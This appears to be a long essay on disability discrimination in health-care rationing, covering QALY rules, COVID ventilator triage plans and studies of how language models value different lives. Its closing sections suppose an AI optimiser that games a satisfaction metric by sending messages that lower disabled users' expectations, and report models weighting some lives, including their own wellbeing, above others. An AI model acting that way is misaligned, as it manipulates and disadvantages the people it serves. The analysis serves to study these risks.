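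Some people told HHS that QALYs can't be discriminatory because many treatments score higher in QALYs than in a simple count of life years. They are right that a count of life years gives no credit for relieving pain or restoring movement. HHS replied that nobody has to use such a count, and that giving more credit for improvements doesn't excuse discounting added years. Another person argued that the QALY is "only one step" in a decision. HHS rightly rejected this too, since one step alone can change the outcome.

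Another worry was that researchers would stop working on QALYs if nobody could act on the results. Most of those who answered HHS's question about this instead expected the rule to lead to more research on alternatives. That research would be welcome, because Paulden and colleagues found inconsistencies in the two best-known alternatives.

Drug makers have a financial interest in which measures of benefit insurers can use. If ICER's comparisons are typical, replacing the QALY with the evLY at the same price per unit of benefit lets companies justify prices about 16% higher on average. A ban on every common measure would benefit the industry more, because insurers would find it harder to show that one drug gives less health for the money than another.

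That doesn't make the disability objection wrong, since the disabled patient who loses the liver has the same complaint whether or not any company profits. But it is a good reason to look closely at how much a proposed ban covers. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) warned that a ban on the QALY alone would let agencies switch to similar measures with the same fault. Families USA (2024), a consumer group, asked HHS to make clear that agencies could use equal-value measures to set fair payments to drug makers. The 2024 rule largely meets both concerns, because it covers any measure that discounts disabled people's added years and leaves other measures available. HHS refused a request to ban every method that compares costs with a general unit of health. Such a ban could easily hurt disabled people, because a state Medicaid program that spends more on drugs may have less to spend on help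 at home.

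## Ventilator rationing in the COVID-19 pandemic

Oregon's commissioners spent years on their list, but in March 2020 hospitals expected to run out of ventilators within weeks, and staff might have an hour or two to choose between patients. Many hospitals and states therefore wrote rationing plans whose rules aimed to save the most lives or the most years of life. Disability organisations challenged several of these plans under Section 504 and other discrimination laws, which still applied.

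### A points system for ventilators

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) is a good example of such a plan. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it or were doing so that spring, according to Suresh, in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?* A triage team, separate from the patient's own doctors, gives each patient a score, if possible within 90 minutes. Patients with the lowest scores come first:

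priority score = points for short-term survival (1 to 4) + points for life expectancy (0, 2 or 4)

The points for short-term survival come from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each. A SOFA total below 6 gives the patient 1 point, 6 to 8 gives 2, 9 to 11 gives 3, and 12 or more gives 4. The team then adds 2 points if it expects death within five years even if the patient recovers, or 4 points if it expects death within one year.

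Hospitals can use the raw scores or sort patients into three groups: red (1 to 3), orange (4 and 5) and yellow (6 to 8). Red patients get ventilators first. If there aren't enough for everyone in a group, younger patients come first, by age band (12–40, 41–60, 61–75 and over 75). Hospitals can also favour people who are vital to the medical response. Remaining ties go to the patient with the lower raw score, and then to a lottery. Each patient gets a trial period on the ventilator. After that, the team may withdraw the ventilator from a patient who is getting much worse if others are waiting.

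The Pittsburgh policy excludes nobody and forbids judgements about quality of life. Some state plans did exclude people, and disability could lower a patient's priority in other ways too:

| Step | How a disability could count against a patient |
|---|---|
| Exclusions (in some state plans) | A diagnosis alone rules the patient out |
| Organ-failure score | A lasting impairment adds points as if it were part of the acute illness |
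| Life expectancy | The patient gets 2 or 4 extra points for a condition that shortens life, or that doctors wrongly think does |
| Tie-breakers | Priority for medical staff doesn't help people who are too disabled to work |
| Reassessment | A patient who recovers slowly because of a disability may seem not to be benefiting |

The least obvious problem is in the organ-failure score (SOFA), which rates the brain using the Glasgow Coma Scale. The scale gives up to 15 points for opening the eyes, speaking and moving. A woman with cerebral palsy who has never spoken gets 1 of the 5 points for speech, so she scores 11 even when she is alert and can follow every instruction. That adds 2 points to her SOFA total. If her pneumonia alone would give her a total of 10, the extra points bring it to 12, her priority score rises from 3 to 4, and she drops from red to orange. If her pneumonia alone would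 give her a total of 3, the extra points don't change her priority score.

Her family could appeal the team's initial decision only by claiming a mistake in the calculation or the tie-breaker, and the team would check its arithmetic and find it correct.

### What changed in Alabama, Tennessee and England

Alabama's emergency plan included 2010 instructions for hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with some kinds of intellectual or cognitive disability, according to the Center for Public Representation's *Alabama Withdraws Discriminatory Ventilator Rationing Policy*. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) lists "profound mental retardation" and "moderate to severe dementia" among the grounds for refusal. Two disability organisations complained to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces discrimination law in health care.

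Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on some state websites, and it was unclear whether any of them still applied. On 8 April the state agreed to remove them and to announce that they were not in effect. It also promised not to single out particular disabilities or use age cut-offs in future. HHS closed the case without a finding of liability.

In Alabama the change was mostly a deletion, whereas Tennessee rewrote its rules. Advocates had complained that its plan would deny ventilators to people with advanced neuromuscular disease, brain injury, dementia and other conditions. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) sets out what the state changed by 26 June:

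- It removed the exclusions and required an individual assessment of each patient.
- It removed long-term life expectancy and told staff to consider only the risk of imminent death.
- It told staff to adjust the survival score where an underlying disability would make it inaccurate. For the woman with cerebral palsy, that could mean ignoring the missing speech points.
- It barred staff from giving a patient lower priority for needing more time or resources because of age or disability.
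- It told hospitals not to reallocate a ventilator that a patient had brought from home.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2020) noted that the Office for Civil Rights had not dealt with the use of resources before. But this case also ended without a finding of liability, so neither agreement settled exactly what the law requires.

In England the difficulty arose from the Clinical Frailty Scale, which NICE told hospitals on 20 March 2020 to use to assess every adult on admission. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), and much of it depends on how much help a person needs with everyday tasks. An 80-year-old who has begun to need help with washing may be in general decline, but a 30-year-old with cerebral palsy may have needed that help all his life and be in good health. Researchers have validated the scale only in people over 65, according to Pulse, a magazine for family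 doctors.

NICE's director of guidelines replied to a letter from an autism charity with new wording (Chrisp, 2020), and NICE amended its guideline on 25 March 2020. The amended text, in NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2021), says that staff should not use the Clinical Frailty Scale for younger people or for people with "stable long-term disabilities", learning disabilities or autism, who should have an individual assessment instead. For everyone else, the scale became one part of a broader assessment, and the guideline gives a score of 5 as an example of where a patient starts to count as more frail.

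NICE apologised in *Module 3* (2025), its closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. It had consulted 17 specialist organisations and a group of large charities, but none of the charities specialised in learning disability or autism. NICE accepts that such charities would very probably have caught the error before publication.

The first version was in force for only five days, but the learning disability charity Mencap told the Inquiry that by then "the genie was out of the bottle". *Insights from Module 3 of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), by Irwin Mitchell, the law firm that helped Mencap give evidence, reports that people with learning disabilities died at six times the general rate that spring. That figure can't show how many, if any, missed intensive care because of a frailty score. NICE cannot monitor how hospitals used the scale, and it notes that the health service never declared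 that demand had exceeded capacity.

In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommended a UK-wide framework, informed by extensive public engagement, for allocating intensive care beds if there are too few. That would at least let the public be consulted before an emergency.

### Near-term survival, long-term survival and quality of life

The 2020 Pittsburgh policy called saving the most patients to hospital discharge a "thin conception" of the greatest good, so it gave some priority to patients expected to live longer. The revised version, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), dropped the five-year test but kept lower priority for patients whom doctors expect to die from an end-stage condition within a year. All else being equal, a patient expected to live three more years now has the same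 priority as one expected to live thirty.

The argument for counting near-term survival is that a ventilator does little good for a patient who will die anyway, while someone who could have survived with it goes without. When patients differ only in long-term survival, the ventilator would save whichever one received it, but one would live longer afterwards. The revised policy leaves out long-term survival because some disabilities shorten life, as do illnesses made worse by poverty, and people with either would lose priority. Doctors in an emergency are also likely to be better at judging whether someone will survive pneumonia than how many decades they have left. The policy leaves out quality of life because there is no widely accepted and practical way to measure it without unfairly disadvantaging disabled people.

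Opponents can reply that the revised rule wastes years of life. Suppose 200 patients need 100 ventilators, and each has a 60% chance of surviving with a ventilator and none without one. Half would live three more years if they survived, and half would live thirty. A lottery would save 60 people on average, who would live a combined 990 more years. Giving every ventilator to the patients who could live thirty more years would also save 60 people on average, but they would live a combined 1,800 more years. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know which patient they were, could expect 9 more years under that rule and 4.95 under the lottery.

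The 810 lost years matter, and the lottery saves no additional lives in return. But it gives people with short life expectancies an equal chance of living out the years they have. The revised policy only partly follows that principle, since a patient with eleven months left can lose priority to one with thirteen. A one-year limit is a reasonable compromise, but it still involves a judgement about how much remaining life is enough to count.

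Tennessee's rule about resources can reduce the number of lives saved, as well as the years of life. If one patient needs a ventilator for three weeks because of a disability, and three others would need it for a week each, ignoring the difference could mean saving one person instead of three. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of the British public, a very large majority chose the patient who needed less time. Defenders of the rule can say that a forecast based on a diagnosis is often a guess, but when the forecast is good, they have to accept that fewer people may survive.

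In the same survey, 74% of respondents would treat a non-disabled patient ahead of one with a profound learning disability. In three other comparisons between patients with different degrees of disability, about as many people chose to toss a coin as chose the less disabled patient. A hospital that followed majority opinion could therefore adopt a rule much like the one Alabama had just withdrawn.

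### How doctors and students ranked patients

Rewriting a protocol doesn't change the attitudes of the people who apply it. In *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization* (2026), Mor, Peled-Raz and colleagues asked 125 Israeli hospital doctors and final-year medical students to rank eight imaginary patients for ventilators. All eight were 50-year-old men with pneumonia and respiratory failure. They differed only in whether they had children, whether they had a job and whether they had been paralysed from the waist down since the age of 22, so they formed four pairs who were identical except for the paralysis. Participants could rank patients equally, so nobody had to choose between the men in a pair.

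Of the participants, 61.6% ranked the paralysed man lower in at least one of the four pairs, and 38.4% did so in all four. The second figure is stronger evidence of bias, because random rankings of the eight men without ties would place the paralysed man lower in at least one pair about 94% of the time, but in all four only about 6% of the time.

Participants with more negative attitudes towards disabled people, such as seeing them as a burden on their families, were more likely to rank paralysed men lower. Each one-point rise in the negative-attitude score was associated with about twice the odds of doing so. Participants who said they had considered the patients' social and family roles were also more likely to rank paralysed men lower, but there was no clear link between doing so and considering the chances of survival. This suggests that most weren't simply making a medical judgement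 about paralysis. Among doctors, 67.1% ranked a paralysed man lower at least once, compared with 44.1% of students.

Mor and colleagues recruited participants through professional groups and social media, so the percentages may not hold for doctors in general. They also didn't randomise the order of the patients. The attitude questions were in the same questionnaire as the ranking, so some participants may have chosen answers that justified the rankings they had just made.

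An earlier exercise at the University of Miami seemed more reassuring. In April 2020, 153 second-year medical students worked in 18 groups to decide which of five imaginary patients should get ventilators. *Medical Student Choices Regarding Ventilator Allocation for People With Disabilities* (Muller and colleagues, 2021) found that the students didn't cite disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator. *Ethics Education in COVID-19* (Brodar, Muller and colleagues, 2021) reported that 11 of the 14 groups that made explicit decisions gave a ventilator to a 25-year-old woman with Down syndrome. None gave one to a 59-year-old man with paraplegia, but he also had cancer and multi-organ failure.

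The two studies measured different things. The woman with Down syndrome was the youngest of the five and had no serious illness apart from COVID-19, so her high rank doesn't show how students would have ranked her against an equally healthy woman without Down syndrome. The students wrote their answers in groups for an ethics course, and some groups worried about appearing to discriminate. The students' reasons for their rankings included quality of life, usefulness to society and life expectancy. A low opinion of disabled people's lives could affect how students judged any of these without anyone mentioning disability.

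Skovira, Sudyk and colleagues (2026) report preliminary findings that disability bias may not affect the clinical decisions of medical students and family doctors, though they say larger studies may be needed. Mor and colleagues' matched pairs are better evidence about ventilators, at least for this kind of paralysis.

### A system trained on these decisions

A hospital might train an AI system on its doctors' past decisions about intensive care. The system would predict each decision from the patient's medical record, and training would adjust it until its predictions were usually right. If doctors tended to give paralysed patients lower priority, the system would have to do the same to predict their decisions accurately, and nothing in the data would mark those decisions as mistakes.

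The system could also apply the bias more consistently than the doctors did. If doctors rank a paralysed patient below an otherwise identical one 55 times out of 100 and treat the two as equals the other 45, a system that always gives the most likely ranking will put the paralysed patient lower all 100 times. When doctors made the decision, the patient had at least some chance of getting one who didn't share the bias.

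Deleting the diagnosis of paralysis from the records wouldn't be enough, because a wheelchair prescription or a home-care package would reveal much the same information. The system might also learn to favour patients with jobs, which would disadvantage disabled people even if it couldn't identify them.

Asking the system to explain its decisions wouldn't reliably expose the problem either. If it had learned to write reasons like the Miami students', an auditor might read hundreds without finding one that cites disability. It would be better to give the system pairs of patients like those Mor and colleagues used and see whether the rankings change.

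Developers could instead train the system to predict who survives. It would no longer copy doctors' preferences directly, but it could still learn from their effects. If doctors had withheld ventilators from people with Down syndrome who then died, the records would show few such patients surviving pneumonia, and the system might give the next one a low priority. Using only the records of patients who received ventilators would avoid this error, but those records might include too few people with Down syndrome to make good predictions.

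Survival scores can also be wrong for one group while working well for another. The revised University of Pittsburgh policy cites evidence that SOFA overestimates deaths among Black patients compared with white patients, and it suggests a different score that seems more accurate. Developers would need to run the same check for disabled patients. When the system gives patients a 40% chance of dying, the death rate should be about 40% for both disabled and nondisabled patients.

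## Language models as judges of which lives are better

A hospital that didn't want to train its own system could put its questions to a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, including memoirs, obituaries and arguments about how to live, then adjust them using people's feedback. A model may therefore have learned a good deal about which lives people want, along with most people's mistaken beliefs about lives they have never led.

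### Choosing between two life stories

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose between fictional lives presented in pairs. A research assistant wrote 28 short biographies, half about women and half about men, covering work, family, hobbies and death. The paper illustrates the format with two stories that the team didn't use in the experiment. One is about Mia, a folk musician who tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis.

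The researchers then varied some details at random. Each character died between the ages of 60 and 90 and had a household income within a third of a typical figure for their job. In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about hardship at work, and in a separately chosen quarter, one story included a sentence about good health.

People read two stories at a time and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Researchers told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and had it judge the same pairs twice, once giving only a letter and once reasoning first. The human sample, weighted to resemble American adults, included 2,907 people who made 29,748 choices. The researchers collected the model's answers before publishing any human results, so GPT-5.4 couldn't have memorised those results.

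| | People | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with its own later answer to the same pair | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of answers given at random | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Estimated share of pairs where it identified the majority's preference | – | 86% | 92% |

A correlation of 0.22 means that two people agreed on 61% of pairs and disagreed on 39%. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person on about two-thirds, so it predicted a stranger's choice better than another stranger did. Part of its advantage was consistency, since people often changed their minds when they saw the same pair again a few weeks later. To separate consistency from knowledge of what people want, the team used this relation:

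correlation between model and person = accuracy × √(person's repeat correlation) × √(model's repeat correlation) × (1 − 2 × minority share)

The minority share is the average fraction of people who truly prefer the less popular life, which the team put at 0.20. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model correctly identifies the life most people prefer. The calculation assumes that it picks at random in the rest. For the immediate answers, 0.86 × 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59 gives the observed 0.33. The accuracy estimates of 86% and 92% are rough, and the data are compatible with anything from about 65% to 100%.

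GPT-5.4 differed from people most clearly in how much it valued length of life. When it answered immediately, it valued longevity relative to income 44% more than people did, although the margin of error doesn't rule out equality. After reasoning, it valued longevity 126% more, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A model with this tendency could be worse for people whose disabilities shorten their lives than one that simply followed public opinion. The order of the stories also affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Anyone who used the model as a judge would have to ask every question in both orders.

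### The good-health sentence

The study did not test disability. The researchers never varied whether a character had an impairment, and they did not weight the human sample by disability.

The good-health sentence comes closest to addressing disability, but not very close. In the sample story about Mia, it adds that she took care of herself and was "seldom ill". In the other sample, a pastor and his wife spend free Saturday mornings "staying in shape by mountain biking", which is a pleasant hobby as well as a sign of health. The other story in each pair left out the good-health sentence, which is very different from describing a disability.

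This sentence shifted GPT-5.4's choices 4.7 times as much as people's when the model answered at once, and 3.6 times as much after reasoning. Careless answers from people don't explain the gap. Dividing each shift by the matching response to income cancels out random answering, and the ratios are still about 3.7 and 4.0. These results don't by themselves show that the model is far more averse to poor health than the public is.

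The human figure is too imprecise to support that conclusion. Its standard error is larger than the estimate, so the 95% range runs from about −1.7 to 3.7 times the estimate. People may have ignored the sentence or responded to it about as strongly as the model did after reasoning. Abdel Haq and colleagues say the human answers are too noisy for an informative comparison. GPT-5.4 clearly favoured characters in good health, but this experiment can't show whether it did so too much.

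A separate questionnaire gives a better idea of the opinions a model would absorb by following the public. Respondents rated how well the statement "I would rather die than live with debilitating pain" described them, and the average was 6.8 out of 10. Respondents who had never had such pain were predicting how they would feel, much like the people whose answers put some health states below being dead in the British value set.

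### Following the majority into its mistakes

Suppose 100 people compare two lives that differ only in that one character becomes paraplegic at 30. Of the 80 people without disabilities, 72 choose the life without paraplegia, and so do 8 of the 20 disabled people. The overall split is 80 to 20, the same as the average in the life-story study.

A model that follows the majority will choose the life without paraplegia, and the study's method would count this as the right answer. It would do so even if all 72 had badly overestimated how unhappy paraplegia would make them, as healthy people did when they predicted their mood on dialysis. Because the method measures accuracy by agreement with the majority, a model that scored better would reproduce the majority's forecasting errors more closely.

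The 72 needn't all be mistaken. Many disabled people would also choose a cure, and someone can have reasons to avoid paraplegia that have nothing to do with happiness. It becomes a problem when a developer uses a choice that people made for themselves to measure how well disabled people live, or to decide whose life to extend.

Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether models recover what people want or repeat "systematic biases that masquerade as preferences". They suggest studying settings where researchers already understand the bias in people's answers. Disability would be a good setting, because researchers have both outsiders' forecasts and disabled people's own reports.

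A model might do better than the public here. Its training text presumably includes blogs and memoirs by disabled people, and research on the disability paradox, which few survey respondents will have read. But GPT-5.4 had to answer as a typical American, and it's uncertain whether different instructions would bring out this knowledge. When the team told the model each respondent's age, sex, family situation and attitudes, the correlation between its choices and people's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for immediate answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. Those details didn't include disability, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a model told to answer as a wheelchair user would choose what wheelchair users choose.

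The team also hopes that models could help researchers learn about populations they can't survey but who appear in written records. For people with dementia or severe intellectual disabilities, a model would probably supply the opinions of relatives, doctors and journalists, who do most of the writing about them.

### Exchange rates between lives

Which life someone would want is a different question from whose life should count for more. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put the second kind of question to language models. They made a model say which of two possible states of the world it would prefer, such as different numbers of people from two countries surviving a terminal illness. They presented each pair in both orders, then gave every outcome a score so that the gap between two scores predicted how often the model would choose one outcome over the other.

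For each group of people, they fitted a curve linking the score to the number of lives:

score = a × ln(number of lives) + b

Two groups of lives are valued equally when their scores are equal. Suppose the score for N lives is a ln N + b, where a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then scores the same as e^2.3, or about ten, American lives, which is roughly the rate the paper reports for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Because the score depends on the logarithm of the number of lives, a modest gap in scores becomes a tenfold difference in lives. In another comparison, with wellbeing measured in QALYs, GPT-4o's choices ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

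A critic who re-ran the experiment with the published code thought the question was ambiguous. Neither option stated what happened to the other group, so the model could have read it as asking which piece of news was more welcome. The critic rewrote the options to say who died as well as who survived. In the critic's run, one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording. The rate between atheist and Christian lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the team had chosen the original wording deliberately and that letting models reason before they answered brought the rates much closer to 1.

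So the tenfold figure is poor evidence of what a model would do in a hospital, where the prompt would be full of other information. But even 1.7 to 1 would be a serious bias in a system that allocated livers. Reasoning doesn't always help. It brought exchange rates nearer to equality, but in the life-story study it moved the value placed on longevity further from the value people place on it.

Mazeika and colleagues describe no groups defined by disability. A later replication with newer models compared lives by race, sex and immigration status, and found very different values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", although the two phrases describe the same people. No replication appears to have included disabled people. One that did would need to test several descriptions, because "uses a wheelchair" and "confined to a wheelchair" could produce different exchange rates for the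 same person.

### What models write about disabled people

There is more direct evidence about how models describe disabled people and answer questions about them. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on 234 ordinary questions and 2,106 versions of them that each mentioned one of nine kinds of disability. For example, one question was how parents can support children's education at home, and one of its other versions was about children with vision impairments. A separate model scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

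The answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower in 23% to 57% of pairs, depending on the model. The rate was highest for questions about speech impairments, at 48% on average. Some mistakes were basic, such as recommending captions to blind people or a screen reader to deaf people. One model suggested a nonexistent credit card scheme for people with mental illness.

The percentages are hard to interpret because they leave out the pairs in which the disability version scored higher. The disability version did worse on tone in 50% to 62% of pairs, and random variation alone could produce a figure near 50%. Panda and colleagues also compared average scores, and found a real drop in quality and tone for one small model on questions about visual impairment. But the disability questions may be harder, since a good answer about teaching a blind child takes more specialised knowledge.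 Larger models tended to make fewer factual mistakes, but their tone was no better.

Special Olympics and Oregon State University studied stories written by language models rather than advice. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 25,000 short stories about everyday situations (Special Olympics, *Is AI Fair?*, 2026). Half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate*. The characters with intellectual disabilities were more often dependent, childlike and supervised, and they tended to be younger even when no age was specified. Other characters were more likely to hesitate about including them, and the stories tended to present them as an inspiration to others, even for doing ordinary things.

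In some cases, these stories were more than 100 times as likely to have a paternalistic tone as stories about other adults. The ratio could be this large even if most of them weren't paternalistic, because the tone may be very rare in stories about other adults. GPT-4-Turbo also did the analysis, so the results depend on what it classed as paternalism. Some people with intellectual disabilities do need help to cross a road, so a story in which someone helps them isn't false. The better evidence of a stereotype is that the same features kept appearing when the request didn't call for them.

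Stereotypes like these could affect a comparison of lives even without an explicit disability weight. Suppose a developer had one model write the biographies and another choose between them. The disabled character would probably make fewer decisions and have less of a life outside other people's care. The second model might then pick the other life for reasons that seem sensible given the biographies.

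Models can also make disability sound too pleasant. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three older models write social media posts as disabled people and compared the results with 1,250 posts by disabled Reddit users. Between 96% and nearly 100% of the models' posts were positive in tone, while 53% of the real ones were negative. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no sign of depression even when it was told to write as someone with depression. Reddit isn't a fair sample, because people often post there when something has gone wrong, and one of the six forums sampled was about depression. But the real posts also often discussed doctors, pain, jobs and money, which the models tended to leave out. A planner who relied on simulated posts like these to assess home care would find few complaints.

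The direction of the error may depend on the task. Bombieri and colleagues mention another study in which models answered questionnaires as if they were disabled people and reported less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. That study's researchers saw this as a stereotype, but part of it could be accurate, since panel surveys find that disability lowers life satisfaction somewhat.

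Researchers have shown that several models rely on stereotypes when they write about disabled people, and that models can give worse answers when a question mentions disability. They have also shown that GPT-5.4 is good at predicting which lives the American public would choose. The claim that a model gives less value to a year of a disabled person's life is so far only an inference from these findings. The further claim that a model would therefore give disabled patients lower priority for treatment is another inference, and studies of medical choices give some reason to doubt it.

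### Equal shares and patients' wishes

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 invented cases about rare diseases. Each case ended with a choice between two actions that a clinician could defend. The researchers had labelled each action with the value it served, such as the patient's benefit, the patient's own choice or justice, but didn't show the models the labels. When one action served justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than they chose any other value. Most of these choices favoured distributing resources equally, and fewer favoured the sickest patients or those with the worst access to care.

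A system that maximised QALYs would instead choose the option with the greatest expected benefit. If a model similarly gave the two liver patients equal claims, it might toss a coin between them, and the paraplegia would make no difference.

However, "equal distribution" in this study includes whether one patient's therapy, at perhaps $2 million a year, takes too large a share of a limited budget. A model that gives weight to equality in this sense could deny an expensive drug to a child with a rare and disabling disease. It would be equalizing spending, which can severely disadvantage people who need more than an average share.

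The preference for justice may also have had more to do with who was deciding than with the patients. Nearly all the justice cases involved a committee. When an individual was deciding, the odds that OpenAI's GPT models would choose the action that respected autonomy were 5.7 times as high as when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues also used an AI model to write the cases, although people with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them. And they didn't compare otherwise identical patients with and without a disability, so their results can't show whether the models would treat the two equally.

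*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 American physicians on 50 dilemmas. In 24 of these, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model still gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. A patient who disagrees with one doctor can look for another, but a hospital that relies on a single model would give everyone the same judgement.

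Chandak and colleagues estimated from each set of choices how much weight the decision-maker gave to autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and justice. Eight of the models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, which included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. This could matter a great deal to a disabled patient who wants treatment that other people think isn't worth having. A man with locked-in syndrome who asks doctors to restart his heart if it stops is relying on them to respect his wishes, whatever they think of his quality of life.

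The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on which values the researchers thought each option served. When a second group of physicians relabelled the options, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. Mostly the same models were still furthest from the physicians, though, so the finding about those outliers is more reliable than the percentages.

### A direct test

Researchers could test the inference about disabled lives by adapting the life stories. They would give one character in each pair a disability, change nothing else, and put the pairs to a model, to people who had never had that disability, and to people who had lived with it for years. If the model's answers usually matched those of the people who had never had the disability on pairs where the two groups disagreed, that would be good evidence that it had learned an outsider's view.

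The experiment would have to be large. The good-health sentence appeared in a quarter of the scenarios, or roughly 7,400 choices, and that still wasn't enough for a usable estimate of how people responded to it. Researchers should ask respondents both which life they would want and who ought to get a scarce treatment. Someone can sincerely prefer not to have paraplegia and still think both patients have an equal claim to the liver, so a model that learned only from answers to the first question could easily get the second one wrong.

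## A worked example: an AI told to maximise healthy life years

Suppose a health service asks an AI system to spend one budget in whatever way produces the most QALYs. The example is constructed, and it is much simpler than any real budget. The money will pay for one of two programmes:

- Programme A gives ten disabled people ten more years of life each, at a quality weight of 0.7.
- Programme B gives eight non-disabled people ten more years each, at a weight of 1.

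A produces 10 × 10 × 0.7 = 70 QALYs and B produces 8 × 10 × 1 = 80, so the system funds B, and ten people die instead of eight. If the health service had asked for evLYs, which give every added year a weight of 0.851, the system would have funded A, by 85.1 to 68.1.

Researchers already design systems with this objective for narrower decisions. Li, Toumazis and Xiang (2026), in *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems*, describe a model that decides each year whether a current or former smoker should have a lung scan. It maximises that person's expected QALYs, so it does not choose between patients. Its quality weights depend on age, sex, smoking and the stage of any cancer, but not on disability. If a developer added a disability weight, each year gained by early detection would count for less, while the harm from scans and false alarms would stay the same. The model might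 then recommend fewer scans for disabled people.

### How a small error becomes the same refusal every time

Programme A adds 100 years of life, so its score is 100 times the quality weight. Programme B scores 80, so the AI would choose A if the weight is above 0.8 and B if it is below.

Suppose the right weight is 0.82 but the value set puts it at 0.78. A would really have produced 82 QALYs, two more than B. The ten disabled people lose all 100 of their years because of this mistake, but it lowers the total by about 2%, which an auditor who checks only the total could easily miss.

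If fifty regions face this choice and use the same system, it rejects A in all of them, and 500 disabled people die ten years early. Errors that varied between regions would partly cancel out, but these regions all take their weight from the same table. If fifty human committees decided instead, each using its own weight, and those weights averaged 0.78 with about two-thirds within 0.05 of that, roughly 17 committees would fund A.

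Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, object to designs that give an organ to whoever has the most expected QALYs "every time". But they don't think human inconsistency is a good substitute, because prejudice concentrates bad decisions on the same groups. The imaginary committees have this fault too, since about two-thirds of them still fund B.

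*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) warns that advanced AI could optimise slightly misspecified objectives at scale, and that a single total can hide who gains and who loses. The fifty regions are a simple example of both problems.

### A programme that the questionnaire barely registers

For the same money, programme C would put lifts in the stations and ramps in the shops of a town where 100 disabled people live. They could get to work and see their friends without planning every trip around stairs, but their pain and difficulty walking would not change. A few would report less trouble with usual activities on the EQ-5D, so suppose the average weight rises by 0.02. Over ten years, C would produce 100 × 10 × 0.02 = 20 QALYs.

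The system never funds C while any unfunded programme scores more than 20, and a health service usually has plenty of those. Neither a better disability weight nor a switch to evLYs would help, because C's score depends only on the change in weight. If the system also controlled existing spending, it would stop maintaining the lifts and spend the money on another programme like B, for a measured gain of 60 QALYs.

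*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) discusses incomplete objectives like this one, including those of recommendation systems that maximise clicks and end up spreading misinformation. It argues that when nobody can describe everything that matters, people need to be able to adjust a system's incentives as its behaviour and the world change. The health service could do this by adding a measure of access once it noticed the lifts had stopped working. But it can correct only the omissions somebody notices, and it could easily overlook people who can't get to a public meeting because the lift is broken.

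### Raising satisfaction by lowering expectations

A developer who wanted the system to recognise programme C might reward the system for reported life satisfaction instead. Suppose C raises its 100 users from 6 to 7 out of 10 for ten years, which is worth 100 × 1 × 10 = 1,000 points. Suppose also that the disabled people in A rate their lives at 7, the people in B rate theirs at 8, and a rating of 1 counts as equal to being dead. A then scores 100 × (7 − 1) = 600 and B scores 80 × (8 − 1) = 560, so C now ranks first.

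Programme D is a chat assistant that talks to the same 100 people every day. It builds nothing, but its users gradually stop expecting to travel, and their satisfaction also rises from 6 to 7.

| Programme | QALYs | evLYs | Satisfaction points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten disabled people live longer | 70 | 85.1 | 600 |
| B: eight non-disabled people live longer | 80 | 68.1 | 560 |
| C: lifts and ramps for 100 people | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
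| D: lower expectations for 100 people | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A very simple model of satisfaction makes the problem clear:

satisfaction = 10 − (what a person expects − what she has)

Suppose a woman expects 9, has 5, and reports a satisfaction of 6. A lift that raises what she has to 6 would bring her score to 7, and so would a conversation that lowers her expectation to 8. If the conversation costs a tenth as much as the lift, a system that maximises satisfaction on a fixed budget will choose the conversation.

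The system could learn to do this without being told to, by trying many messages and sending more of the ones that precede higher scores. A message made up entirely of true sentences might mention how few people like her commute by train and praise those who have made peace with staying at home.

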